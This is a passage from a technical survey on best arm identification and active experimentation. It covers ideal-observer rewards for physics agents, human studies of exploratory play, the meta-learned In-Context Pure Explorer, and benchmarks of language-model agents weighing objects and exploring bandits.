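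A separate calculation, acting as an ideal observer, determines the reward. It starts with a list of possible combinations of masses and forces, all equally likely. After each action, it simulates what would have happened under every combination and raises the probability of those that fit what did happen. The agent's reward is the resulting drop in uncertainty about either the masses or the forces. An episode ends when the agent has removed 95% of the initial uncertainty or runs out of time. Because the designers fixed this stopping rule, the agent learned only which actions to take before stopping.

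Li and colleagues trained recurrent and non-recurrent networks, and both gathered more information than random actions did. They recorded ten episodes with each goal in new worlds. The agents gained 3.1 bits on average about the property they were trained to find, compared with 2.7 bits about the other property. Agents trained to find masses most often chose a bouncing path with rapid changes of direction, which makes sense because a heavy puck is slow to change course. Those trained to find forces tended to choose a smooth path.

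The difference of 0.4 bits is statistically detectable but small, and it comes from twenty episodes. It may be small partly because almost any movement reveals something about both properties. Li and colleagues also note that their reward is limited by its assumption that an agent can simulate the world accurately and update its probabilities correctly. How well the agent learns to experiment depends on the observer that scores it, and a real learner would make mistakes that this observer doesn't.

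An agent with this reward would also not be good at finding the heaviest object. It gets the same reward for a bit of information about the lightest object as for a bit that helps separate the two heaviest. In the running example, an experimenter who wants to know all four masses would weigh each object equally often, while one who wants only to find the heaviest should use about 6% of the weighings on objects 3 and 4 combined. A reward for reducing uncertainty about which object is heaviest would be closer to best arm identification than one for reducing uncertainty about the masses.

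### How people run the same kind of experiment

The puck world comes from a study of people, *Intuitive experimentation in the physical world* (Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018). In it, 64 adults judged which of two pucks was heavier, or whether they weighed the same, and whether the pucks attracted or repelled each other. Two more pucks moved around as distractions. One group could drag the pucks with a mouse for 45 seconds, a second group only watched pucks moving by themselves, and each member of a third, "yoked" group watched a recording of one participant's session from the first group.

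The active group answered 58% of the questions about mass correctly, compared with 46% for the passive group and 45% for the yoked group. Chance was 33%. Across both kinds of question, the active group was significantly more accurate than each of the other two. Active participants shook pucks back and forth and knocked them together, and those who moved the pucks faster did better on the mass questions.

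People in the yoked group had to interpret movements they did not choose, like a network given someone else's pokes. They saw the same movements as the active participants but learned less from them. Bramley and colleagues suggest that people interpret a movement's result better when they know what it is meant to test and where the hand is about to go. If networks work in a similar way, an agent may lose accuracy when someone else chooses its pokes even if those pokes are just as informative.

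An ideal observer of the kind that Li and colleagues later used for their reward also extracted much more information about mass from the movements than people did. After a session, the observer had only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty left about the masses, compared with about 1 bit about the forces, yet people were worse at judging masses than forces. *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (Bramley and Ruggeri, 2022) offers an explanation. Evidence about mass comes in short bursts, when pucks collide or change direction quickly, and the result of a collision depends so sensitively on the angle that a small error in seeing it spoils the inference. An attraction, by contrast, is visible as a gradual swerve.

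Bramley and Ruggeri gave a similar task to 101 children aged four to ten and 24 adults, but each question had only two possible answers, so participants began with 1 bit of uncertainty. When asked about mass, the active children produced evidence that would leave an ideal observer with an average of 0.13 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.26 bits for the active adults. Across all conditions, the quality of the evidence did not depend on age, but adults answered more accurately. Over both kinds of question, they were right 82% of the time and children 72%. Most of the active children shook the pucks, which is one of the best ways to reveal mass, but only one of the twelve active adults did. Adults more often moved the distracting pucks out of the way, which produces cleaner evidence that may be easier for a fallible observer to use.

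*Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* (Siegel, Magid and colleagues, 2021) gives the closest human parallel to the effect of the mass gap. The experimenters showed children aged four to eight two tubes holding different numbers of marbles, secretly tipped one tube into a box, and let the children shake the box for as long as they liked before guessing which tube it was. Over 16 pairs of numbers, the children shook the box for steadily longer as the pairs became harder to tell apart, and their times had a correlation of 0.95 with the predictions of a simple model of hearing. The number of marbles in the box did not affect how long they shook it.

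The model measures how different two numbers sound by the difference between their logarithms, divided by the noise in hearing. On this scale, 8 and 2 marbles are 4.8 times as far apart as 8 and 6. If every shake were an independent reading and the children wanted the same accuracy each time, they would need about 23 times as many shakes for the harder pair. However, their times rose linearly with difficulty, and they guessed wrong more often on the harder pairs. An experimenter who wants to save time would also accept lower accuracy when evidence comes slowly. The children had an advantage over the block agents because they knew the two alternatives and could judge the difficulty in advance, whereas an agent in the block task has to poke the blocks to learn how close the top two are.

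Siegel and colleagues could vary the difficulty without changing the contents of the box, whereas changing the difficulty in the block experiments meant changing the gap between the blocks' masses. Siegel and colleagues also compared the amount of exploration with a numerical model's predictions, rather than testing only whether it changed in the expected direction. Denil and colleagues could have done the same, since they had the complete mass distribution and could simulate as many episodes as they wanted.

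The human studies also suggest a way to find out why a trained agent errs. The evaluator can record the agent's pokes and the resulting movements, then pass them to an ideal observer that knows the simulator's physics and the distribution of masses. If the observer names the heaviest block far more often than the agent does, the agent gathered good evidence but misread or forgot it. A better network or a separate measuring tool might fix that. *PhysCaP* (2026) takes the second approach, giving a general-purpose robot agent modules that measure mass and stiffness. If the observer does no better than the agent, the agent poked the wrong blocks or stopped too early, which are the faults that best arm identification can diagnose.

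## Neural networks trained to identify the best arm

The block agents' training was a form of meta-learning, in which training on many problems produces a network that can learn about a new one without changing its weights. Later researchers gave such networks tasks in which each sample returns a number, so they could run the classical procedures on the same instances. In one case they could also calculate the optimal policy exactly.

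### Learning across instances

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) sets out the training loop:

1. Draw an instance from the prior, such as a set of arm means.
2. Clear the network's memory.
3. Let the network choose samples for a whole episode and feed each reading back to it.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network predicts the resulting rewards more accurately, and return to step 1.

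The network isn't given the instance, so its response can't differ between instances that produce the same readings. Its best response, the Bayes-optimal action, is the one with the highest average reward over those instances, weighted by how often each one produces those readings in training. The designer doesn't have to write down the prior or a formula for updating it, because the mix of training instances determines both.

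Early tests supported this argument on small problems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared recurrent networks with exact Bayes-optimal agents on prediction tasks and on bandits where the aim was to earn reward. Averaged over ten trained networks per task, the networks and the optimal agents behaved almost identically. In the examples shown, networks trained on 20-step episodes still matched the optimal agents over 30 steps.

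*Learning Not to Learn* (2020) tested whether networks also learn to recognize when exploration is not worthwhile. One of two arms always gave the same reward, and the other gave an uncertain reward. Across 400 trained networks, the amount of exploration followed the theory for a Bayes-optimal agent that knows the length of the episode and the size of the uncertainties. When the uncertain arm was not worth investigating, the networks chose the fixed arm every time.

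### How the In-Context Pure Explorer works

Those agents earned reward as they sampled and did not decide when to stop. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) applied meta-learning to best arm identification in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. Their In-Context Pure Explorer (ICPE) uses two transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Both receive the full history of arms sampled and readings obtained.

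The first transformer, the inference network, outputs the probability that each arm is the best. Training episodes are simulated, so the best arm is known and the network can learn from partial episodes labelled with it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that arm. If the first arm is the best in 70% of the episodes that begin with a certain set of readings, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives that arm a probability of 70%. With enough training, the network's output therefore approaches the posterior, the probability that each arm is the best given the prior and the readings.

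The second transformer, the policy network, estimates the value of sampling each arm and of stopping. Each sample gives a reward of −1, and stopping gives a reward of λ times the highest posterior probability, where λ is the value, measured in samples, of an answer that is certain to be correct. ICPE takes the action with the highest estimated value. When it stops, it outputs the arm to which the inference network assigns the highest probability.

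Suppose that a correct answer earns λ = 40, each sample carries a penalty of 1, and the leading arm has a posterior probability of 0.80. Stopping now has an expected value of 32. If one more sample would raise the highest probability to 0.84 on average, stopping after that sample is worth 33.6 − 1 = 32.6, so the agent should continue. If the sample would raise it only to 0.82, stopping after it is worth 31.8, so the agent should stop now unless a longer run of samples would do better. This is the recursion for a fixed penalty per sample, with a penalty of 1/λ when a correct answer earns 1.

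The value of stopping depends only on the readings collected so far, so after an episode ends, the training method can calculate the value of stopping at any earlier point. This trains the stopping rule on every step, including those where the agent continued.

The remaining task is to choose λ so that the error rate matches δ. During training, the method regularly measures the share of correct answers, p, and changes λ by a small amount proportional to (1 − δ) − p. This raises λ when accuracy is too low, so the agent samples for longer, and lowers it when accuracy is higher than necessary, so the agent stops sooner. Training can end when accuracy holds steady at 1 − δ and λ has almost stopped changing.

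Russo and colleagues prove that this scheme gives an optimal policy that meets the accuracy target if each λ has only one optimal policy. The guarantee can fail when policies tie. Suppose one policy is right 88% of the time with 4 samples and another is right 92% of the time with 6. At λ = 50 both are worth 40, so an optimal agent may choose the first and miss a target of 90%. Choosing between them with equal probability would meet the target with 5 samples on average.

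### Results with noisy arms

The main experiment used between 4 and 14 arms, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The means were drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4 times the number of arms, with a minimum gap between the best and second-best arms. This minimum is 0.4 in the main text but 1 divided by the number of arms in the appendix, which is 0.25 for 4 arms and 0.07 for 14. Episodes were limited to 100 samples. Each of the three training runs was evaluated on 300 new instances, with 15 episodes per instance.

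| Arms | Average samples | Samples per arm | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 91% |
| 6 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 91% |
| 8 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 12 | 18.9 | 1.6 | 91% |
| 14 | 22.2 | 1.6 | 91% |

ICPE took fewer than two samples per arm throughout. The number per arm doesn't grow as arms are added because the range of the means also widens. Most arms in a large set are therefore far below the best, and one sample is often enough to rule them out.

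Track-and-Stop and a version of top-two sampling, both with the practical stopping threshold, took more samples than ICPE and were right more often. Another baseline used ICPE's own inference network but always sampled the arm that currently looked best, stopping when that arm's probability of being the best reached 90%. It also took few samples on average, but some runs were very long, and its accuracy fell below 90% when there were many arms. Repeatedly sampling the leader gives little information about a challenger that has been sampled only once. The comparison suggests that much of ICPE's reduction in samples comes from using the prior, and that its learned choice of samples makes it more reliable.

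### Why it can use fewer samples than the lower bound

ICPE is not δ-correct, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. One of three reasons for its advantage over the classical procedures is that it has information about the smallest gap.

As in Bechhofer's plan, a known smallest gap removes the near-ties that an experimenter would otherwise have to rule out. Consider two arms whose means differ by exactly 0.4, with the same noise and δ as in the experiment:

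| Procedure or bound | Total samples |
|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop with the practical threshold, if averages equal the true means | about 50 |
| Lower bound if any gap is possible | 22 |
| Equal division planned for a gap of 0.4 | 12 |
| Lower bound if the gap is known to be at least 0.4 | 5.5 |

Without the guarantee, the two means move by a total of 0.4 in the hardest alternative. With it, the other arm must lead by at least 0.4, so the means move by a total of at least 0.8, which quadruples the evidence per sample. Russo and colleagues derived bounds for any number of arms. In the running example with four objects, their formulas give a minimum of between 5 and 15 samples at δ = 0.05 if the experimenter knows that the smallest gap is at least 0.2, compared with 22 otherwise.

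The prior also includes the range of the means and how often each pattern occurs. With four arms, no mean can be above 1.6, so a very high reading is more likely to include a large positive error than one would think from the reading alone. A classical procedure uses the average without adjusting for this.

Second, ICPE has to be right only on average over the prior, so it can save samples by answering early on the hardest instances.

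The size of this saving depends on near-ties. A guaranteed minimum gap excludes them, so the number of samples grows only like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, whereas Jang and colleagues found that it grows like 1/δ for priors that allow near-ties. The Gaussian experiment therefore leaves out the instances that would account for most of the samples under an unrestricted prior.

The third source of the difference in sample counts is the stopping rule. ICPE's λ falls until accuracy is close to the 90% target, while the classical thresholds are cautious and lead to more sampling than the target requires. ICPE therefore uses fewer samples partly because it is less accurate. A fairer test would lower the classical thresholds until those procedures also made errors 10% of the time on these instances, and would tell them the smallest gap.

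### Finding structure without a description

The classical procedures need a description of how readings depend on the arms. A meta-trained network can learn this relationship from simulated episodes, and several experiments tested whether ICPE did so.

In the simplest task, readings had no noise, and the agent had exactly as many samples as there were arms, from 4 to 20. ICPE learned the best strategy, which is to sample each arm once, and was right almost every time. Random sampling does much worse, missing the best of 20 arms in 36% of episodes. A standard reinforcement-learning agent and an agent that always sampled the most probable answer also became less accurate as the number of arms grew.

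Another experiment hid the answer in one of five arms. The mean of this "magic" arm was the best arm's number divided by five, so a mean of 0.6 meant that arm 3 was the best. The agent had to discover this code during training. With noise of 0.1 on the magic arm, four readings are enough to decode the answer about 95% of the time. ICPE's sample counts were close to the theoretical minimum at every noise level. ICPE also needed fewer samples than a rule that used the same inference network and always chose the sample expected to reduce uncertainty most. Both reached 90% accuracy, but the rule stopped sampling the magic arm sooner as its readings became noisier.

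Russo and colleagues then built chains in which each magic arm gives the position of the next and the last gives the position of the best arm. Readings were exact, and the agent knew where the chain began. With two magic arms, ICPE sampled the first, then the second, and named the best arm without sampling it. With longer chains, it sampled arms at random until it found a magic one and followed the chain from there. In one episode with six magic arms, it reached the best arm on its sixth sample, the same number that following the whole chain would have taken. Sampling the best arm before naming it makes sense, because an agent that joins a chain partway cannot tell whether the next arm is the best arm or another link.

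The binary search experiment is the easiest to check against an exact optimum. The agent looks for a hidden number between 1 and K, and each guess reveals whether the number is higher or lower. The agent answered correctly in all 100 new tasks for each K. The last column below was calculated for this report and describes a perfect searcher, assuming that guessing the number itself also reveals it.

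| K | log₂ K | Longest search by ICPE | Average search by ICPE | Average for a perfect searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 3.71 | 3.72 |
| 64 | 6 | 6 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| 128 | 7 | 7 | 5.49 | 5.57 |
| 256 | 8 | 8 | 6.61 | 6.54 |

The longest searches have length log₂ K, and the differences between the averages are within the reported uncertainty. A few averages fall below the optimum because the test numbers were chosen at random. The network learned an optimal search, as far as 100 tasks can show.

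ICPE did less well when episodes were long. In other experiments, sampling one arm sometimes also revealed readings of others, much as a poke in the block task can set several blocks moving. With 5 arms and a fixed budget of 25 samples, ICPE identified the best arm more often than every other method tested. With 10 arms and 50 samples, it was right 59% of the time in one arrangement, compared with 73% for a procedure based on Track-and-Stop. In another arrangement, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 62% for uniform sampling. Russo and colleagues suggest that the network had difficulty learning which early samples led to success many steps later.

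### What changes when the prior is wrong

ICPE's accuracy target is defined over the training prior, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy on a particular instance or under a different prior. To test the effect of changing the prior, Russo and colleagues drew new arm means from Dirichlet distributions, which produce sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions and a uniform distribution ranged from 0 to 4. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 92%, and was lowest with 8 arms at the largest shift. The average number of samples barely changed, staying between 7.6 and 7.8 with 4 arms.

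These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Four means that add up to 1 are usually too close together for eight readings with noise of 0.5 to identify the best one 91% of the time. The experimenters must therefore have rescaled the means or enforced a minimum gap, and the almost constant number of samples suggests that the shifts did not make the task much harder. A more demanding test would use smaller gaps than any in training. Six readings per arm are enough for 92% accuracy on two arms with a gap of 0.4, but for only 57% with a gap of 0.05. A δ-correct procedure would keep sampling in the second case, but training only on larger gaps gives an agent no reason to.

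Even the average guarantee needs checking, because a trained network only approximates the optimal policy. An evaluator who repeatedly checks accuracy during training and stops at the first satisfactory result may stop on a lucky batch of instances. Robbins described the same problem for a single experiment. Russo and colleagues recommend either using a sequential test designed for repeated checks or fixing the length of training in advance.

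### Comparisons with a stronger reference

Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, extended the method to problems with infinitely many possible answers, such as locations or directions. In one task, the agent must find a hidden direction in space from noisy measurements along directions it chooses. The learned agent reached the 90% target but took more samples than a version of Track-and-Stop that is given how measurements depend on the hidden direction. Every direction was equally likely, so uniform exploration was best. This left the learned agent little to gain from its training, and it still had to learn the stopping rule from experience.

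Learned sampling mattered much more when the agent searched for a hidden point by asking, in each dimension, whether the point was higher or lower. Agents that chose their own queries were right about 90% of the time. In the setting that demanded the most precision, the same system with random queries was right 69% of the time in 6 dimensions and less than 1% of the time in 20 dimensions. The method also met its target when searching for the highest copper concentration in real geological survey data from regions left out of training.

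None of these experiments with noisy readings calculated the best possible policy. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, designed a task small enough to solve exactly. The agent must guess a hidden answer, and can first use several tools that return noisy evidence. Each use discounts the final reward. The tools' discounts, their reliability and the prior change in every episode, and the agent receives them at the start. The optimal policy earned an average of 0.77 over 256 tasks, compared with 0.72 for a policy that looked only one tool use ahead and 0.68 for the best plan fixed in advance.

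Wu and colleagues trained transformers with different rewards and compared their choices on 1,024 histories where the optimal policy and the one-step policy choose different actions. Agents rewarded only for the final outcome chose the optimal action 88.7% of the time. Those rewarded for immediate progress after each tool use chose it only 11.4% of the time and followed the one-step policy in 86.5% of cases. Both groups had learned about equally accurate probabilities for the hidden answer, so the difference came from how they used the evidence. Giving agents more credit for later progress moved the agents' choices from the one-step policy to the optimal one. The two rewards also led to contrasting choices in a small language model that received the same tasks as text.

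The agents in this experiment knew exactly how reliable each tool was. An agent that has to learn this from rewards, as in the block task, faces a harder problem, and the result doesn't show that it would come as close to the optimum.

Another approach uses a learned model only to predict readings and leaves the decisions to a statistical procedure, which subtracts the predictable part of each reading to reduce noise. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) used this approach to compare two decision rules by the revenue they produced. The procedure took about 105,000 samples on average without a predictor and about 41,000, or 61% fewer, with TabPFN, a model for tabular data.

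The saving depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and readings, because the predictions leave a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance. TabPFN's correlations of 0.82 and 0.76 for the two arms leave about 37% of the variance on average, close to the 39% of samples the procedure still needed. A language model that had not been trained on the task had a correlation of 0.28 for one arm and almost zero for the other, and it saved only 3% of samples. The procedure identified the better rule in all 3,000 repetitions with every predictor, so in this experiment a poor predictor slowed the procedure but caused no errors.

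## Language-model agents that weigh objects and gather evidence

Networks such as the In-Context Pure Explorer learn how to sample by training on many episodes of one kind of task. General-purpose agents are large language models that instead get their instructions in plain words. They write code, call tools and read the results, and they have to work out for themselves what to measure and when they have measured enough. Several research groups tested such agents in 2026, and one of their tasks is close to the weighing problem in the running example.

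### Three mugs that look the same

*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 30 simulated tasks with a robot arm. The agents move the arm in small steps and decide which camera images and sensor readings to look at. In one task, three mugs look identical but have masses of 0.18, 0.36 and 0.72 kg. The agent has to find the heaviest by weighing them and put it in a green bin. A scoring program checks that the agent has gripped and lifted all three mugs and that the heaviest ends up in the bin.

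OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the task by weighing each mug once. For each weighing, it gripped the mug, sent 20 upward commands and then 20 commands that held the arm still, and read the force sensor. The readings were −8.64 N for the left mug, −12.19 N for the middle one and −6.86 N for the right one. Astra correctly put the middle mug in the bin. The run took 614 control steps, or about 31 seconds of simulated time. Astra never converted the readings into masses. They include the load of the gripper, but it adds the same amount to each reading, so the differences between the mugs stay the same.

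The other six agents did less well. The table gives their results on the mugs and on all ten tasks where the main difficulty is identifying the right object. In the middle two columns, a task counts only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

| Agent | Identified the right object | Completed the task | Mug task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 80% | 2 of 3 |
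| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 60% | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 30% | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 10% | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 10% | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Most agents usually identified the right object but could not move it reliably. The mug results count completed tasks, so a failure may mean that the agent misjudged the weights, skipped a mug or dropped the right one. With only three attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 37% would succeed every time in about one experiment in 20. All the attempts started from the same scene, with the heaviest mug in the same place.

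### How many lifts the mugs require

Diao and colleagues do not give the noise of the force sensor. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 N. The weights of the two heaviest mugs differ by 3.53 N, so one lift of each would put them in the wrong order about three times in ten million. Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound for a 5% error is only about half a weighing, so the experimenter can stop after lifting each of the three mugs once, as Astra did.

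An agent that knew the three masses in advance, but not which mug had which, could do better by stopping when it found the 0.72 kg mug, or by naming the third mug without lifting it if the first two were lighter. This strategy takes about 1.7 lifts on average. The instruction and the scoring program don't allow it because they require the agent to weigh every mug, so the task does not test whether an agent can judge when to stop.

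Closer masses would make the task a real test of sampling. The next table keeps the noise at 0.5 N and varies the difference between the two heaviest mugs. The third mug is light enough to need only one lift. The last column uses the practical stopping threshold from Track-and-Stop at a tolerated error of 5%, and assumes the averages equal the true weights.

| Difference in mass | Chance that one lift each misleads | Lifts needed of each of the top two |
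|---|---|---|
| 360 g | 3 in 10 million | 1 |
| 100 g | 8% | 5 |
| 50 g | 24% | 19 |
| 20 g | 39% | 127 |

At 50 g, an agent that lifted each mug once and then answered would be wrong in a quarter of episodes, and one that lifted all three mugs equally often would waste about a third of its lifts on the lightest.

The real sensor seems to be far more precise than 0.5 N. If the left mug is the 0.36 kg one and the right mug the 0.18 kg one, Astra's readings exceed the mugs' weights by 5.10, 5.13 and 5.10 N. A constant gripper load of about 5.11 N explains all three to within roughly 0.02 N. With noise that low, an agent would need 19 lifts of each of the two heaviest mugs only if their masses differed by about 2 g or less. To test sampling, a designer would do better to add noise to the sensor.

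The designer would also have to decide what counts as a sample. An agent can hold a mug still and read the sensor many times, which averages out electrical noise with little effort. An error from a tilted grip stays the same throughout the hold, so the agent can reduce it only by putting the mug down and gripping it again.

### Sorting cubes by mass

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes a related task among its 35 simulated tasks. Three identical-looking cubes have masses of 50, 100 and 200 g, and the agent must place them in three zones in order of mass. Putting any cube in the wrong zone ends the episode as a failure.

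Sorting all the cubes by weight is harder than finding the heaviest, because the closest pair may be anywhere in the order. Here the closest pair is the two lightest cubes, whose weights differ by 0.49 N. With noise of 0.5 N, one lift of each would misorder them 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the two heaviest. An agent that has to sort the cubes should therefore weigh the light ones more often than an agent that only has to find the heaviest.

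Maurya and colleagues tested language models in three stages. Five models first described what makes the task difficult, and human graders scored their descriptions between 90% and 100% on the cubes. The models then wrote plans, which scored in the same range. In the last stage, GPT-5.5 carried out the task by choosing one movement command at a time, with camera images and force readings after each. It never succeeded with the cubes, even when given their exact positions. Its success rate over the 16 tasks in this stage was 11%, or 19% with exact positions.

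The zero is weak evidence about GPT-5.5's ability to judge weights. By default, an episode ends after 24 commands, and weighing three cubes and then placing them takes more than 20 even without a mistake. An agent that fails one grip may run out of commands before it finishes sorting.

Three robot policies trained on demonstrations also scored zero on the cubes. They did not use the force sensor, which the task depends on. But a policy that reliably placed the cubes in a random order would still be right one time in six, so scoring zero in 100 attempts means that these policies also had trouble handling the cubes.

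### Laboratory experiments without a procedure

The mugs and cubes need only a few readings, whereas *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 35 simulated laboratory experiments in which the agent must also choose the instruments and conditions. In 30 of them, the agent determines a quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring or the concentration of an acid. In the other five, it builds the best device it can, such as a bridge that carries as much load as possible. The agent works through a robot arm, reads the instruments through cameras and submits one result. It succeeds only if the result is within tolerance, valid readings support that result, and the agent has tidied the bench.

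The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7%, while the other four agents reached at most 8.6%. For each of the three strongest agents, 49% to 56% of failed runs ended after the agent had collected enough readings.

Gao and colleagues found causes for that figure other than poor decisions about when to stop. Some agents misread a digit and submitted a wrong value, and others left a part out of place on the bench. Better sampling rules would not help an agent that misreads an ammeter by a factor of ten. In the 30 measuring tasks, agents sampled until the budget ran out in only 8.6% of failed runs.

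Gao and colleagues also tested how well agents gather evidence when handling the equipment isn't an obstacle. On five measuring tasks, they gave three agents commands that always worked, such as one that moves a part to a named place. The agents still chose what to measure, read the instruments and decided when to answer. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%, DeepSeek's from 0% to 80% and Kimi's from 0% to 70%. When agents received only the finished readings, on 27 tasks, they calculated the right answer at least 96% of the time. Agents that can handle the equipment therefore mostly collect enough evidence on these tasks. However, the tasks have a fixed tolerance, so an agent that took five times as many readings as necessary would score just as well.

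The five building tasks are closer to best arm identification, because the agent has to compare designs and deliver the best. In 80% of the runs, the agent measured at most one design. In 66% of the runs, it never measured a design of its own because it had failed to seat a block, mount a lens or place a weight. The bridge task also allows only one test, since the agent loads the bridge until it breaks. At most 14% of the runs could therefore be cases of early stopping, where the agent measured one design and chose not to try another.

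The unused budget is better evidence that agents stop too soon. Among the unsuccessful runs that the agent ended itself, 51% left more than a third of the budget unused. The score depends on the final device, not on the time spent, so these tasks resemble the fixed-budget setting, where unused samples have no value. An agent that stops early therefore gives up a chance to improve its answer, unless it has run out of materials or can no longer repair a mistake.

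Gao and colleagues also compared each device's performance with that of the best known design for the same instance. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.55 of the best known performance, the same as a textbook design would average if it were chosen without any experiment and built perfectly. But Opus met the required standard in 30% of its runs, whereas the textbook designs would meet it in only 6% of instances. Every successful run departed from the textbook design, so experimenting helped the agents that managed to do it.

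### Choosing the precision of a measurement

In the classical problem, every reading of an arm has the same noise. In *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses how precise each measurement is, and more precise measurements use more of a fixed budget. The agent observes a simulated physical system, decides what to measure and when, and then predicts the system's later state. Some versions change the laws of physics, for example by making gravity follow an inverse law instead of an inverse-square law, so the agent cannot rely only on remembered formulas.

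According to the theory, a weighing with half the standard deviation provides as much evidence as four ordinary weighings, so it is worth buying if it costs less than four times as much as one. An agent should also save the expensive weighings for objects that are hard to tell apart.

Jain and colleagues found that four Gemini models made poor predictions. For the system of moving objects, they measured error as a fraction of the diagonal of the box containing them. Always predicting the centre of the box, which requires no measurements, would give an error of at most 0.5. With ordinary physics and a basic prompt, three of the four models had larger errors: 6.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 5.97 for 2.5 Flash and 1.93 for 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.29.

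These errors could come from choosing uninformative measurements or from drawing the wrong conclusion from good ones. Giving the same readings to a program that knows the form of the physical law would separate the two causes, just as an ideal observer can separate bad poking from bad interpretation in the block task. In a simpler version, Gemini 2.5 Pro knew the form of the law and had to estimate one number, the strength of an unfamiliar effect. Its estimates were accurate when the effect was absent but consistently too low when it was present. Jain and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards standard physics.

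### Committing too early and trusting names

Two studies gave language models plain bandit problems with no physical apparatus. In both, the agent earned reward as it sampled, so it should be compared with a method that is good at earning reward, not with one designed to identify the best arm.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other models, A and B, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In each of 50 rounds, the agent saw how often it had chosen each model and how well each had done. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one model within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs they settled on B. The classical UCB rule, which adds a bonus to rarely tried options, usually chose A in most rounds while still trying B.

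Fifty rounds are too few to reliably detect the difference between 60% and 50%. The lower bound for a 5% error is about 520 trials, and even an experimenter who divided the 50 rounds equally would name the wrong model about a quarter of the time. The fault is in deciding so soon, since a careful agent could also end up with the worse option. After three trials of each, B has the better record about 25% of the time, and the two are tied about 30% of the time. An agent that then settles on B and never tries A again cannot correct the mistake.

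The second study, *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), removed the noise as well. Its three options always paid 75, 50 and 25, so three trials were enough to find the best. Only the options' names differed between conditions. In the helpful condition, the option that paid 75 was called "Highest" and the one that paid 25 was called "Lowest", and in the misleading condition these two names were swapped. The table gives the regret in a version where the agent knows it is playing a bandit problem. Regret is 0 if the agent always chose the best option and 1 if it always chose the worst. UCB, which ignores names, has a regret of 0.15.

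| Model | Random strings as names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo had a regret of 1.00 with misleading ranks, which means it always chose the worst option. Gemini mostly ignored the names, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the clothes had realistic descriptions that pointed to the wrong choice. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

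Using names is reasonable if they are usually right. A Bayes-optimal agent with a strong prior that "Highest" has the largest payoff should choose it first and may never need to try another. Such a prior gives the misleading condition almost no probability. A payoff of 25 does not contradict the name, because the other options could have even lower payoffs, and the agent never sees the payoff that would correct it. A δ-correct procedure cannot fail in this way, since it must be reliable on every instance. In a weighing task, if one object is called "lead block" and another "foam block", an agent may pick the right one without lifting anything, and its accuracy is then not evidence of how well it samples.

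The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues moved all the payoffs below zero, to −25, −50 and −75, although the differences between the options stayed the same. UCB and the identification procedures depend only on these differences, so an agent that followed the theory would not react to the change.

### Adding rules for exploring and stopping

Telling an agent to explore is the easiest remedy, but it does not always help. When Austin and colleagues warned models that the names might mislead, the models tried slightly more options. Adding an instruction to explore increased the number much more. Both changes usually lowered regret when names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. The prompts replaced one fixed assumption about names with another that also did not depend on what the agent observed.

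Jain and colleagues tried a longer prompt that describes a systematic way to plan measurements. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's error in all six versions of the system of moving objects, for example from 1.93 to 0.67 with ordinary physics. It raised the error of Gemini 3 Flash, which was already much better, in four of the six versions. It also raised the error of the weakest model, 2.5 Flash Lite, from 6.61 to 48.32 with ordinary physics.

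In the laboratory tasks, Gao and colleagues gave agents a handout with the complete procedure and formulas. The handout did not raise any agent's success rate when the agents also had to handle the equipment. When the commands always worked, it lowered the rate from 90% to 80% for GPT-6 Astra, from 80% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 40% for Kimi. The agents followed the steps without adapting to the state of the bench. For instance, they read a pointer before it had come to rest.

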